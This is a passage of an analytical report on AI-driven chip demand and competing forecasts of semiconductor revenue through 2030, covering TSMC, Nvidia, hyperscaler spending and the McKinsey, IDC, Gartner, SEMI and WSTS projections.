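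Alphabet expects its servers to last six years and its data centres seven to 40, so a building can hold several generations of servers. If data-centre construction slowed, chip sales wouldn't have to fall as far, because companies would still need to replace the servers in existing buildings. But a company short of cash can delay those purchases by running its old servers for another year or two.

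### Orders at TSMC and Nvidia

TSMC expects demand for AI accelerator wafers in 2026 to be 11 times what it was in 2022, which is growth of 82 percent a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* (2026). Because the figure counts wafers, price increases can't inflate it. Memory makers got most of their extra revenue by charging more for each bit, but AI processors have risen sharply in volume.

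Prices rose for these processors as well. Omdia put sales of AI chips for data centres at just under $10 billion in 2022. Nvidia's data centre business took in $89.0 billion and then $107.6 billion in its two latest quarters, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). Together, that is about 20 times the 2022 figure in half the time. The comparison is inexact because Nvidia also sells networking equipment and complete systems. Still, revenue grew so much faster than the number of wafers that sellers must be getting far more per wafer.

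TSMC also raised its forecast for revenue from making AI accelerators between the two symposia. On its January 2025 earnings call, it expected annual growth in the mid-40s percent for the five years from 2024. In January 2026 it raised this to the mid-to-high 50s. MacroMicro (2026) reports that the rate rose from 50 percent to between 56 and 59 percent after the April call, but the January forecast was already above 50 percent, so the April increase was probably smaller than these figures imply.

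A difference of about 12 points a year builds up quickly:

1.45⁵ ≈ 6.4, while 1.56⁵ ≈ 9.2 and 1.59⁵ ≈ 10.2

AI accelerator revenue in 2029 would be 6.4 times its 2024 level under the older guidance and 9 to 10 times under the newer guidance, an increase of roughly 50% in the projected revenue. TSMC raised its forecast for the whole chip market in 2030 by the same proportion. AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of TSMC's $122 billion revenue in 2025, or about $22 billion. If that revenue grew at the newer guidance's rate, it would reach $130 billion to $140 billion in 2029, more than TSMC's total revenue in 2025.

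TSMC has also raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth at each earnings call since January, from nearly 30 percent to "over 30%" in April, slightly more than 40 percent in July and 44 percent in October, according to MacroMicro and Focus Taiwan. Together, the revisions add about $17 billion to expected 2026 sales. Higher volume does not account for all of the growth. MacroMicro attributes part of the first quarter's growth to price increases for the most advanced processes, although Nenni described TSMC's wafer prices as stable.

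TSMC is investing for the growth that the forecast predicts. In April it planned capital expenditure near the top of a $52 billion to $56 billion range for 2026, and by October it had raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion. Chief financial officer Wendell Huang cited demand over the next few years, including from AI agents.

Nvidia reported that its data centre revenue in the quarter to October 25 was 110 percent higher than a year earlier. Sales to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, rose 71 percent. Sales to all other customers, including smaller AI clouds and industrial companies, rose 195 percent to $47.5 billion. These other customers added about $31 billion, more than half of the growth, and hyperscalers added $25 billion. Demand has broadened, but many of the new buyers have much less cash than Microsoft or Alphabet.

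Nvidia expects revenue to grow about 75 percent in its 2028 financial year, which ends in January 2028, up from an earlier forecast of 70 percent. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, repeated the 75 percent forecast on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). If Nvidia meets its forecast of $130 billion for the final quarter of the current financial year, the last three quarters alone should total about $342 billion. Growth of 75 percent would bring next year's revenue to well over $600 billion.

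Some of that will come from higher prices. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs on orders it had already accepted, which will lower its gross margin from 74.8 percent to 71 or 72 percent. The company plans new prices for the next financial year.

### From training to inference

Training a model is a project with a budget and an end date, while demand for running the model (inference) grows with use, and customers often pay for inference directly. In May, TSMC expected training and inference to contribute equally to growth in 2026, but by August TSMC's Li Xiang said inference was replacing training as the main reason to build AI systems, 聯合新聞網 reports.

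Amazon (2026) reports that the number of tokens processed by Bedrock, the service through which its customers run AI models, rose nearly 17-fold in the year to the third quarter.

Agents account for part of this growth because they work in steps. Suppose a user gives a model 2,000 tokens of text and gets a 1,000-token answer, for a total of 3,000. If an agent starts with the same text and takes 20 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, the conversation grows to 22,000 tokens, about seven times as many. If the model had to reread everything at each step, it would process 230,000 tokens of input over the whole task.

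The KV cache avoids most of that repetition but uses more memory. When an agent has to wait for a program to run or a web page to load, the system can keep the cache in expensive DRAM, move it to flash, or delete it and recompute it later. Agents also create files, logs and search results, which need storage.

AI agents use CPUs to run the code they write and to search databases between calls to the model. Nvidia expects its CPU revenue to more than double in its next financial year. MacroMicro also reports demand for power management chips, which WSTS counts as analog. This demand may help explain why analog sales are recovering, but its effect on total chip sales is small, since WSTS expects all analog chips to add only $17 billion in 2026.

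Inference makes chip demand more durable in one way, because a company with paying users can postpone training its next model more easily than it can stop running its current one. Inference also ties chip sales more closely to what users will pay.

### How far ahead the orders reach

Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers are some of the best evidence of demand for AI chips over the next few years. These contracts require Nvidia to buy components and manufacturing capacity, so they reflect the sales Nvidia expects rather than orders its customers have placed. The total rose from $119 billion in late April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Nvidia attributes the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts.

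| When Nvidia must buy | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 to January 2027 | $69bn | 18% |
| Financial year to January 2028 | $203bn | 52% |
| Financial year to January 2029 | $92bn | 24% |
| Later | $26bn | 7% |

*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Kress told investors the supply agreements extend to the end of the decade. However, 70 percent of the money is due by January 2028 and only 7 percent after January 2029. The contracts are therefore strong evidence for 2027, fair evidence for 2028, and almost no evidence for 2030.

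Alphabet had even larger obligations at the end of September, with $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and similar obligations. These cover inventory and energy as well as computing capacity. Google Cloud's backlog of work that customers have signed for but Google hasn't yet delivered grew from $240 billion in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) to more than $460 billion one quarter later.

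Adding such figures would count the same demand several times. An AI developer signs a contract with a cloud company, the cloud company orders accelerators from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders wafers from TSMC and HBM from a memory maker. The four suppliers can each show investors a contract, but all of them depend on the developer's ability to pay.

Some of the orders may also be duplicates, as in the 2021 shortage, and these would disappear once supply caught up. Outsiders can't easily tell how many of the current orders are duplicates.

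Some evidence suggests that buyers put accelerators straight into use. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.25 million a year, and that customers were taking up the capacity almost as fast as the company added it. Kerravala reports that hyperscalers got Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, into production in about a month, half the time its predecessor took. Buyers could still be stockpiling memory or flash, which are easier to store and resell.

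Budgets are weaker evidence than contracts because a company can change its plans at any time. At the start of 2026, Meta's forecast of its spending for the year had a range of $20 billion. In July the range was still $15 billion, from $130 billion to $145 billion (Meta, 2026). If companies can't plan the current year more precisely than that, a forecast for 2030 based on their plans must be very rough.

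### What could reduce demand

Cash is the most immediate limit. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined free cash flow (what remains after capital expenditure) fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had sales of $46.0 billion that quarter and capital expenditure of $51.1 billion. LaC News24 reports that the four and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

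Managers reply that the investment is paying off. AWS sales grew 39 percent, the fastest rate in almost five years, and Jassy expects growth of more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure grew 48 percent and Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, says that demand still exceeds supply.

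The largest companies could also keep spending without much new debt. Bank of America's upper estimate for 2027 is $1.163 trillion of capital expenditure and a cash shortfall of about $163 billion, which implies around $1 trillion of cash from operations. If lenders refused to cover the shortfall, the companies could still spend that $1 trillion, provided they paid little to shareholders and their other businesses held up. The second condition is not guaranteed, as growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter to 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third.

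AI developers are a bigger worry, because part of the cloud companies' growth comes from them. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. With losses that large, OpenAI needs investors or lenders to pay for its computing.

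Nvidia has started to provide some of that support itself. It has guaranteed up to $118 billion of other parties' obligations, including $105 billion for a data centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. It has also signed $102 billion of agreements to use cloud services and lease data centres, so some companies are both its customers and its suppliers. These arrangements help buyers borrow more cheaply than they could alone. But if those buyers got into trouble, Nvidia would lose sales and owe money at the same time. The arrangements also make Nvidia's revenue a less independent sign of demand than it used to be.

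Investors have become more nervous. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent on the day after its third-quarter results, their worst day ever. Lower share prices don't by themselves reduce orders, and Nvidia raised its growth forecast during the slump. But smaller AI cloud companies and developers, whose purchases have grown fastest, depend on outside money, so a long slump could quickly reduce their orders.

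Opposition to data centres has also become a practical problem. In November 2026, American voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). A developer who loses a vote in one town can usually try another, but the search takes time, and chips can't be installed until there is a building for them. Microsoft has already cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data centre capacity.

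Electricity could cause longer delays. TSMC expects the industry to add 30 to 40 gigawatts of capacity a year, up from 5 to 6. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt, so this would take the output of 30 to 40 new reactors every year. TSMC has no special knowledge of power plants or grid connections. Cloud companies are trying to solve the problem, and Alphabet has bought Intersect, a company that provides energy for data centres. Half of what TSMC expects would still be about three times as much capacity a year as before, but anyone who had built chip factories for the full amount would have built too many.

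Export rules have had less effect on Nvidia so far. Since November 19, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Nvidia had already left data centre computing revenue from China out of its forecast. Kress responded to the new rules by saying that demand far exceeded supply, so Nvidia expected its performance to remain strong, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. This is convincing while the shortage lasts, because other customers will buy any chips that China can't. The same reasoning applies less to makers of flash memory, whose Chinese customers have already cut their orders because they lack GPUs.

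Chip revenue could also fall short because buyers switch to cheaper accelerators. Amazon makes its own, called Trainium, and Mint reports that Google has begun selling TPUs directly to a few outside customers. When an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to protect its market share, Kress avoided the question. TSMC would probably make many of the competing chips, so it has less to lose. But the industry's revenue would drop if buyers paid a smaller markup for the same computing power.

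The hardest risk to judge is that AI needs less computing for each task. Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of about 13 each year. Meta expects to make its Muse models more than 10 times as cost-efficient within a year. If people kept asking for the same work at the same quality, most of the new data centres would soon be unnecessary.

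So far, use has grown faster than efficiency. TSMC's figures put inference tokens at nearly 500 times their 2022 level and accelerator wafers at 11 times, so the industry processes about 45 times as many tokens for each new wafer. On Amazon's Bedrock, Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much as a year earlier, while total tokens grew 17-fold. If other customers' spending grew at a similar rate, the average price per token fell about 60 percent, but total spending still rose sharply. Users also tend to move to better models and longer tasks when prices fall, which offsets part of the saving.

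Large further savings are possible. Li estimates that time spent moving data between chips can push the utilisation of expensive accelerators below 40 percent. If better connections raised it from 40 to 60 percent, the chips already installed could do 50 percent more work. If demand then grew more slowly, cloud companies could meet a year or more of that growth without buying new chips.

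## What independent forecasters expect for 2030

Research firms, consultants and trade bodies published forecasts for 2030 between January and October 2026, with central figures ranging from $1.6 trillion to $2.3 trillion. All of these are below the $2.6 trillion that WSTS now expects for 2027. Both sets of forecasts can be right only if revenue falls between 2027 and 2030, but hardly any of the forecasters predict a fall. The discrepancy is partly due to the 2030 forecasts all predating WSTS's December revision, which raised its 2027 forecast by 36 percent from June, according to 聯合新聞網's *全球半導體市場規模 明年衝2.59兆美元！WSTS大幅上修預測* (2026).

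### The forecasts side by side

In September 2025, before memory prices rose sharply, PwC's *Semiconductor and beyond 2026* forecast 2030 chip sales of $1.03 trillion, and IDC's *Semiconductor Market Outlook* (2025) forecast $1.219 trillion. Seven months later, IDC's *Semiconductor Market to Surge Past the Trillion-Dollar Threshold* (2026) forecast $1.75 trillion.

The forecasts kept rising over the summer. In July, DIGITIMES said the chip market could exceed $2 trillion by 2030, starting from WSTS's June forecast (Huang, 2026, *AI supercycle could drive semiconductor market beyond US$2 trillion by 2030*). At the end of August, SEMI, the equipment makers' association, also expected more than $2 trillion, twice the earlier projections (Taipei Times, 2026). Yole expects $2.4 trillion, but in 2031 (Chen, 2026, *Chip revenue heads to US$2.4 trillion on price, not volume, Yole says*). At the start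 of October, McKinsey raised its 2030 forecast from $1.6 trillion to $2.3 trillion (李, *麦肯锡上调2030年半导体预测44%至2.3万亿美元，出货量几乎没变、全靠DRAM涨6倍*).

Some forecasters look only as far as 2027. TechInsights' *Chip Observer* (2026), published in June, forecasts more than $2 trillion for that year. Four months earlier, the firm's *McClean Report February 2026* (2026) forecast $1,046.8 billion for 2026.

| Forecaster and date | Starting figure | What it counts | Last figure given | Growth a year |
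|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reaching 2030 or later** | | | | |
| PwC, September 2025 | $627bn (2024) | Chip sales | $1,030bn (2030) | 8.6% |
| IDC, September 2025 | $800bn (2025) | Chip sales | $1,219bn (2030) | 8.8% |
| McKinsey, January 2026 | $775bn (2024) | Wider measure | $1,600bn (2030) | 13% |
| TSMC, April 2026 | $656bn (2024) | Chip sales | over $1,500bn (2030) | 15% |
| IDC, April 2026 | $843bn (2025) | Chip sales | $1,750bn (2030) | 16% |
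| DIGITIMES, July 2026 | $796bn (2025) | Chip sales | over $2,000bn (2030) | 20% |
| SEMI, August 2026 | $796bn (2025) | Chip sales | over $2,000bn (2030) | 20% |
| Yole, September 2026 | $672bn (2024) | Chip sales | $2,400bn (2031) | 20% |
| McKinsey, October 2026 | about $960bn (2025) | Wider measure | $2,300bn (2030) | 19% |
| **Stopping at 2027** | | | | |
| TechInsights, June 2026 | about $830bn (2025) | Chip sales | over $2,000bn (2027) | 55% |
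| Gartner, August 2026 | $809bn (2025) | Chip sales | $1,940bn (2027) | 55% |
| WSTS, December 2026 | $796bn (2025) | Chip sales | $2,599bn (2027) | 81% |

A few of the table's starting figures are reconstructed. The table uses WSTS's 2025 count for DIGITIMES and SEMI. For Yole, it uses the 2024 figure from the firm's earlier report. The starting figures for TechInsights and McKinsey's October forecast are calculated backwards from their growth rates.

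The growth rates for 2030 look very different from one another, but most of the difference comes from 2026. IDC's April forecast goes from $1.29 trillion in 2026 to $1.75 trillion in 2030, so growth after 2026 is

(1.75 ÷ 1.29)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 8 percent a year

SEMI expected sales of more than $1.5 trillion in 2026, and reaching $2 trillion by 2030 would take growth of 7.5 percent a year. The same calculation gives 7.3 percent for DIGITIMES, starting from WSTS's June figure, and just under 7 percent for TSMC. These forecasters therefore closely agree that growth after 2026 will be about the industry's average for the past decade. They disagree about sales in 2026, with later forecasts giving higher figures. "More than $2 trillion" leaves room for faster growth, but forecasters seem mostly to have taken the newest estimate for the current year and added ordinary growth. Doing the same with the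 $1.8 trillion that WSTS expects for 2026 would give about $2.4 trillion for 2030.

Morningstar, which advises investors, gives only growth rates. Its *Semiconductor Industry Outlook 2026* forecasts growth of 11 to 19 percent a year through 2030. At those rates, annual sales would rise from $796 billion in 2025 to between $1.3 trillion and $1.9 trillion in 2030. Sales in 2026 will almost certainly exceed $1.3 trillion.

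### What McKinsey's wider measure adds

McKinsey's $1.6 trillion forecast for 2030 and TSMC's $1.5 trillion measure different things, so the first doesn't directly support the second. McKinsey's forecast starts from a 2024 estimate of $775 billion, which is $95 billion to $145 billion higher than the $630 billion to $680 billion it gives as the most common estimates.

Part of the gap comes from device makers that design their own chips, such as Apple. Suppose a phone maker pays a foundry $40 to make a processor. An outside supplier with a 50 percent gross margin would have charged $80 for it. Most analysts count the $40, but McKinsey counts $80 because it adds the profit a supplier would have earned. McKinsey values all such chips at $52 billion for 2024.

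Cloud companies also design chips for their own data centres and never sell them, so sales-based estimates leave these chips out. McKinsey estimates their value at $25 billion, based on what the companies spend on research, production and administration.

The third addition concerns AI accelerators packaged with HBM. Analysts usually credit the designer with the value of the processor and packaging, and the memory maker with the value of the HBM. McKinsey credits the designer with the value of the whole package, including a margin on the memory. This would count the HBM twice unless McKinsey also subtracts it from the memory makers' sales. McKinsey also keeps the full margin on GPUs that come with free software, while other analysts deduct part of it for the software.

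Finally, McKinsey thinks the usual estimates miss some Chinese sales because many Chinese chipmakers publish little financial data. It combines reported revenue with estimates from factory capacity and its own models, and arrives at $93 billion for companies headquartered in China. All other companies account for the remaining $604 billion.

These amounts do not simply add up to the gap, because the usual estimates already include a lot of Chinese revenue and the foundry's share of in-house chips. McKinsey gives no separate dollar amounts for the packages, the software or the missing Chinese sales, so it is clear what the wider measure adds, but only roughly how much each part contributes.

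The wider measure is better for some purposes. If Google replaces a purchased GPU with its own TPU, sales-based estimates fall even though Google is using as many chips as before. But readers can't use a forecast based on the wider measure to judge whether the industry will reach a target set in chip sales.

van Gerven (2026), in *Rethinking the chip market pushes 2030 estimate to $1.6T*, explains that the figure is more than an update of McKinsey's old $1 trillion, because it comes from a fundamentally different way of measuring. That is right, but the new measure accounts for less than half of the difference. McKinsey expected growth of 13 percent a year from 2024, which roughly doubles the market by 2030. Applied to the usual $630 billion to $680 billion, the same growth gives $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion. The usual forecasts were $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion. So faster growth added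 about $300 billion, and the wider measure added another $200 billion to $300 billion.

A similar conversion shows how far McKinsey was from TSMC. TSMC had the 2024 market at $656 billion, so on TSMC's count McKinsey's forecast becomes

1,600 × (656 ÷ 775) ≈ $1,350 billion

which is at least 10 percent lower than TSMC's own figure. They also disagreed about how the market would get there. Steady growth of 13 percent would have brought McKinsey's wider total to about $990 billion in 2026, or roughly $840 billion on TSMC's count. TSMC expected more than $1 trillion that year. McKinsey had a long, even expansion in mind, while TSMC's forecast has one enormous year followed by four ordinary ones.

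McKinsey was also unsure of its figure. Its summary gives a range of $1.5 trillion to $1.8 trillion, but its scenarios for AI adoption go as low as $1.1 trillion.

### Higher prices, not many more chips

McKinsey's October forecast keeps the wider measure and moves the range to $1.7 trillion to $2.6 trillion, with a middle estimate of $2.3 trillion. It replaced the $1.6 trillion estimate after less than a year, so the older figure is now useful mainly as a record of what McKinsey expected before the memory boom.

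What hardly changed is the number of chips. McKinsey still expects the industry to process about 7 percent more wafers each year, 李 reports, which makes 40 percent more by 2030. Revenue grows by 19 percent a year, or about 2.4 times in total. Revenue per wafer therefore has to rise by

2.39 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 1.7 times

between 2025 and 2030. Without that rise, the market would reach only about $1.35 trillion. The rise includes a change in mix as well as higher prices for the same product, because a wafer of AI processors sells for far more than a wafer of sensors. Creative Strategies' *The Semiconductor Gigacycle* has a striking example of this: AI chips took up less than 0.2 percent of wafers in 2024 but brought in about 20 percent of chip revenue.

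Yole expects less growth in volume than McKinsey. Chen describes an industry that nearly quadruples its revenue by 2031 while shipping barely more silicon than today, whereas McKinsey expects 40 percent more wafers. Both firms expect most of the new revenue to come from higher prices and more valuable products. SEMI's forecast for chipmaking materials supports them for the near term. Factories buy materials roughly in proportion to what they process, and SEMI expects material sales to grow by about 11 percent in 2027, from $83 billion to $92 billion, while WSTS expects chip revenue to grow by 44 percent.

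McKinsey expects leading-edge chips, which it defines as those made with processes of 7 nanometres or less, to contribute $710 billion of the growth from 2025 to 2030, memory $560 billion, and everything else $100 billion. In its January forecast, which covered 2024 to 2030, leading-edge chips contributed about $510 billion and memory about $255 billion, less than half the new figure. The headline of 李's article attributes the whole upgrade to DRAM, which is an exaggeration, because leading-edge chips also contribute about $200 billion more than before.

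Wafer prices used to fall during the first two years after a process came out, by about 10 percent a year for the 28-nanometre process and 25 percent for the 150-nanometre one. Prices of leading-edge 3- and 5-nanometre wafers are instead rising by 2 percent a year or more, because AI companies want more of them than foundries can make. McKinsey expects revenue from chips for servers and data centres to grow fastest, from $330 billion in 2025 to $1.2 trillion in 2030. It expects wireless chips to come next, adding only $205 billion.

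Memory is the less secure part of the forecast. According to McKinsey, DRAM prices have risen about sixfold since early 2023 and are about 550 percent higher than past experience would suggest for this rate of output growth. McKinsey thinks supply may start to catch up with demand around 2027 if memory makers' expansion plans go well. Prices would then fall, though probably not to their historical level.

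Adding McKinsey's $560 billion to the $230 billion of memory sales that WSTS counted in 2025 gives about $790 billion in 2030. McKinsey's own count for memory was higher than WSTS's in 2024, and if the same was true in 2025, the 2030 figure could be closer to $870 billion. These totals are 44 to 49 percent below the $1,535 billion that WSTS expects from memory in 2027. McKinsey's forecast is therefore consistent with a steep fall from that level, though McKinsey may never have expected sales to get that high.

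McKinsey's wider measure also makes its $2.3 trillion figure higher than it would be by WSTS's count. McKinsey's implied figure for 2025 is about 21 percent higher than WSTS's. If that percentage gap holds, $2.3 trillion corresponds to about $1.9 trillion of chip sales as WSTS counts them. If the gap instead stays at about $170 billion, it corresponds to about $2.1 trillion.

### What IDC and Gartner expect after the boom

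IDC published the only year-by-year path among these forecasts, and it shows that the industry did not foresee the jump in memory sales. In September 2025, IDC expected memory sales of $220 billion in 2026 and $235 billion in 2030, with small declines in 2027 and 2028. It expected the whole market to grow by at least 5.4 percent every year. By April 2026, IDC had raised its memory forecast to $595 billion for 2026 and $790 billion for 2027.

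IDC raised its 2030 total by 44 percent in those seven months. Its memory forecast for 2026 rose by 170 percent, so it evidently did not expect all the extra memory revenue to last. IDC says memory prices will return to normal but stay higher than before the AI boom.

Its published figures allow a rough guess at what "normal" means. IDC expected other chips to bring in $694 billion in 2026. In its older forecast their sales grew by 47 percent from 2026 to 2030. The same growth from the new starting point gives $1,020 billion, which leaves

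1,750 − 1,020 = $730 billion

for memory in 2030. That would be 8 percent less than IDC expected for 2027, and less than half of what WSTS now expects for that year. If IDC has also become more optimistic about AI processors since September 2025, as seems likely, it must have even less memory revenue in its total.

IDC expects data centres to account for $843 billion of chip sales in 2030, up from $477 billion in 2026. Sales of all other chips, including those for phones, cars and factories, would grow by less than 3 percent a year, from about $810 billion to $907 billion. IDC, too, expects expensive memory to hurt phone makers in 2026, and it blames tariffs, interest rates and energy prices for the weakness in cars.

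Gartner's August forecast has totals only up to 2027, but it does say how the market will divide in 2030. According to Gartner, AI data centres will account for more than 53 percent of chip revenue in 2030, compared with 36.5 percent in 2026. In 2026 that share is worth $568 billion, and all other uses bring in $987 billion. If the other uses bring in the same amount in 2030 and make up 47 percent of the market, the total is

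987 ÷ 0.47 ≈ $2,100 billion

This is an illustration, not Gartner's forecast. Cheaper memory would also reduce spending on chips for phones and PCs. If revenue from uses other than AI dropped by a fifth, the total would be only $1.7 trillion with the same 53 percent share for AI. A rising AI share is therefore a poor guide to the size of the market, because part of the rise could come from the rest of the market shrinking.

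In April Gartner warned companies against supply agreements that run beyond 2027 at unfavourable prices, and expected no real relief on prices before late 2027, according to Evertiq's *Gartner* (2026). The warning makes sense only if Gartner thought prices were likely to fall eventually. It also called memory inflation "profound, but not perennial", Network World reports. Its tone had changed somewhat by August, when it expected tight supply in 2027 despite new factories and said AI demand would support memory revenue "through 2027 and beyond".

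Gartner raised its 2026 forecast from $1.3 trillion in April to $1.56 trillion in August. Its 2027 forecast of $1.94 trillion was close to WSTS's June forecast, but WSTS's December forecast is a third higher, so Gartner will probably raise its own.

### SEMI's $2 trillion

SEMI's forecast is the most confident, but SEMI explains its method the least. Clark Tseng, its senior director of market intelligence, said on August 31 that chip sales could "absolutely" pass $2 trillion in 2030, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI改寫半導體成長曲線 SEMI上修預估值：2030年產值突破2兆美元* (2026). He attributed this to AI data centres, which need advanced logic, HBM and flash drives.

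聯合新聞網's *SEMI總裁：台灣是AI重鎮 2030半導體營收衝2兆美元* (2026) reports that SEMI's president, Ajit Manocha, gave the same figure for 2030 a few days later in Taipei. Asked about fears that AI would be a brief craze, he said AI was still at an early stage and that quantum computing would follow.

In October, however, Manocha gave a much later date for the same amount. *SEMI 预测：半导体市场规模 2035 年有望达 2~3 万亿美元* (IT之家, 2026) reports that he forecast $2 trillion to $3 trillion by 2035 at SEMI's trade show in San Francisco. *SEMI CEO sees US$3 trillion chip industry by 2035* (Liu, 2026) reports that he called $2 trillion by 2035 entirely achievable in an interview there. If sales reach $2 trillion in 2030, the low end of his range means no growth over the next five years, and the high end means growth of 8.4 percent a year. He was most likely using round numbers in a speech and didn't intend to withdraw the September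 forecast, but the discrepancy suggests that readers shouldn't treat the 2030 figure as the output of a careful model.

Manocha's forecasting record is better than that suggests. He told the San Francisco audience that he had forecast $1 trillion for 2030 when he took over SEMI in 2017. Few people agreed with him then, he said, but his date turned out to be four years too late.

Tseng's equipment forecasts are more specific, and they complicate the revenue forecast. SEMI now expects chipmakers to spend $220 billion on wafer-processing equipment in 2028, up from $117 billion in 2025. Testing and packaging equipment brings the 2028 total to about $254 billion, compared with the $229 billion SEMI forecast at midyear. Manocha counts 102 new fabs due to start production by 2029, with 82 already under construction. This new capacity allows the industry to sell more chips in 2030, but it also makes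 it harder for memory makers to keep charging the prices that lifted revenue in 2026.

### Forecasts for whole AI systems

Companies that sell AI hardware have given some much larger numbers for 2030, but these are not forecasts of chip revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry enters giga cycle as AI infrastructure spending reshapes demand* reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, described AI hardware as a $1 trillion market by 2030. Nvidia spoke of $3 trillion to $4 trillion of AI infrastructure over five years.

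Nvidia gave its estimate in the summer of 2025, on its earnings call for the second quarter of its 2026 financial year. The figure covers complete systems and is a total for several years. Spread evenly, it comes to $600 billion to $800 billion a year. That now looks modest, since the four largest cloud companies already plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, although not all of that is for AI.

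Creative Strategies, a research firm, expects the market for AI servers to grow from about $140 billion in 2024 to between $800 billion and $850 billion in 2030. If chips make up 70 to 90 percent of a server's cost, as assumed above for Alphabet, the chips would be worth roughly $560 billion to $765 billion, which is within IDC's figure of $843 billion for all data centre chips. Adding either AMD's or Creative Strategies' figure to a forecast for the chip market would count the same processors and memory twice.

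### The fall after 2027

The WSTS forecast from December changes what the older figures mean. If chip sales reach $2,599 billion in 2027 and $2,000 billion in 2030, they will have fallen by

(2,599 − 2,000) ÷ 2,599 ≈ 23 percent

IDC's 2030 forecast of $1.75 trillion would mean a 33 percent fall from the $2.6 trillion WSTS expects in 2027, and TSMC's $1.5 trillion would mean a 42 percent fall. McKinsey's $2.3 trillion is 12 percent below the WSTS figure at face value, or 27 percent below if $1.9 trillion is the right conversion. Even the top of McKinsey's range for 2030 only equals the WSTS figure for 2027.

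聯合新聞網 describes the December forecast as showing the industry reaching major institutions' 2030 targets early. That is a fair description for SEMI's and DIGITIMES's figures, since both said "more than" $2 trillion and neither gave any sign of expecting sales to shrink. DIGITIMES started from a WSTS forecast of $1.9 trillion for 2027, so reaching $2 trillion by 2030 required growth of only 1.5 percent a year from there. It may have expected a pause, or it may just as easily have picked the next round number. Neither SEMI nor DIGITIMES predicted the 23 percent fall, which comes only from comparing these summer forecasts with a winter forecast for 2027.

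IDC and McKinsey, by contrast, both said that memory prices would fall, and Gartner's advice on contracts suggests that it expects the same. None of the three has published a forecast in which total chip sales fall, and they may have expected growth in AI processors to make up for cheaper memory. That would be much harder after a peak as high as WSTS now expects, because sales of other chips would have to grow by $600 billion after 2027 just to offset a 39 percent fall in memory revenue.

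The forecasts PwC and IDC made in September 2025 are out of date. Chip companies sold more in the first nine months of 2026 than either had expected for the whole of 2030. ASML's 2024 forecast of "over $1 trillion" is also out of date, and McKinsey has withdrawn its forecast of $1.6 trillion.

IDC's April forecast is harder to dismiss. Its 2030 figure could still be right if the revenue it missed in 2026 came from prices that don't last. The 2026 figure is clearly too low, as sales had nearly reached $1.29 trillion by September, but memory accounts for four fifths of the difference between it and WSTS's figure. Raising the 2030 total by the same amount would assume that memory makers can keep charging 2026 prices until 2030, and IDC had already rejected a milder version of that assumption.

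The fall also depends on whether WSTS is right about 2027. If Gartner's forecast of $1.94 trillion for that year is right instead, a 2030 total of $2 trillion would mean almost no growth over three years. IDC's $1.75 trillion would then be a 10 percent drop, slightly more than the 8 percent drop in 2023.

On WSTS's figures, a repeat of the 2021 to 2023 memory slump would bring the total down to $2 trillion if sales of other chips held steady. But those sales are unlikely to stay flat for three years. If they grew by 7 percent a year, they would reach about $1.3 trillion in 2030, and memory would have to fall by 55 percent for the total to be $2 trillion, a slightly worse fall than the one after the dot-com crash.

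WSTS plans to update its autumn forecast on March 2, 2027, according to Libnanews. Sales for all of 2026 should be known by then, which will give forecasters a new starting point.
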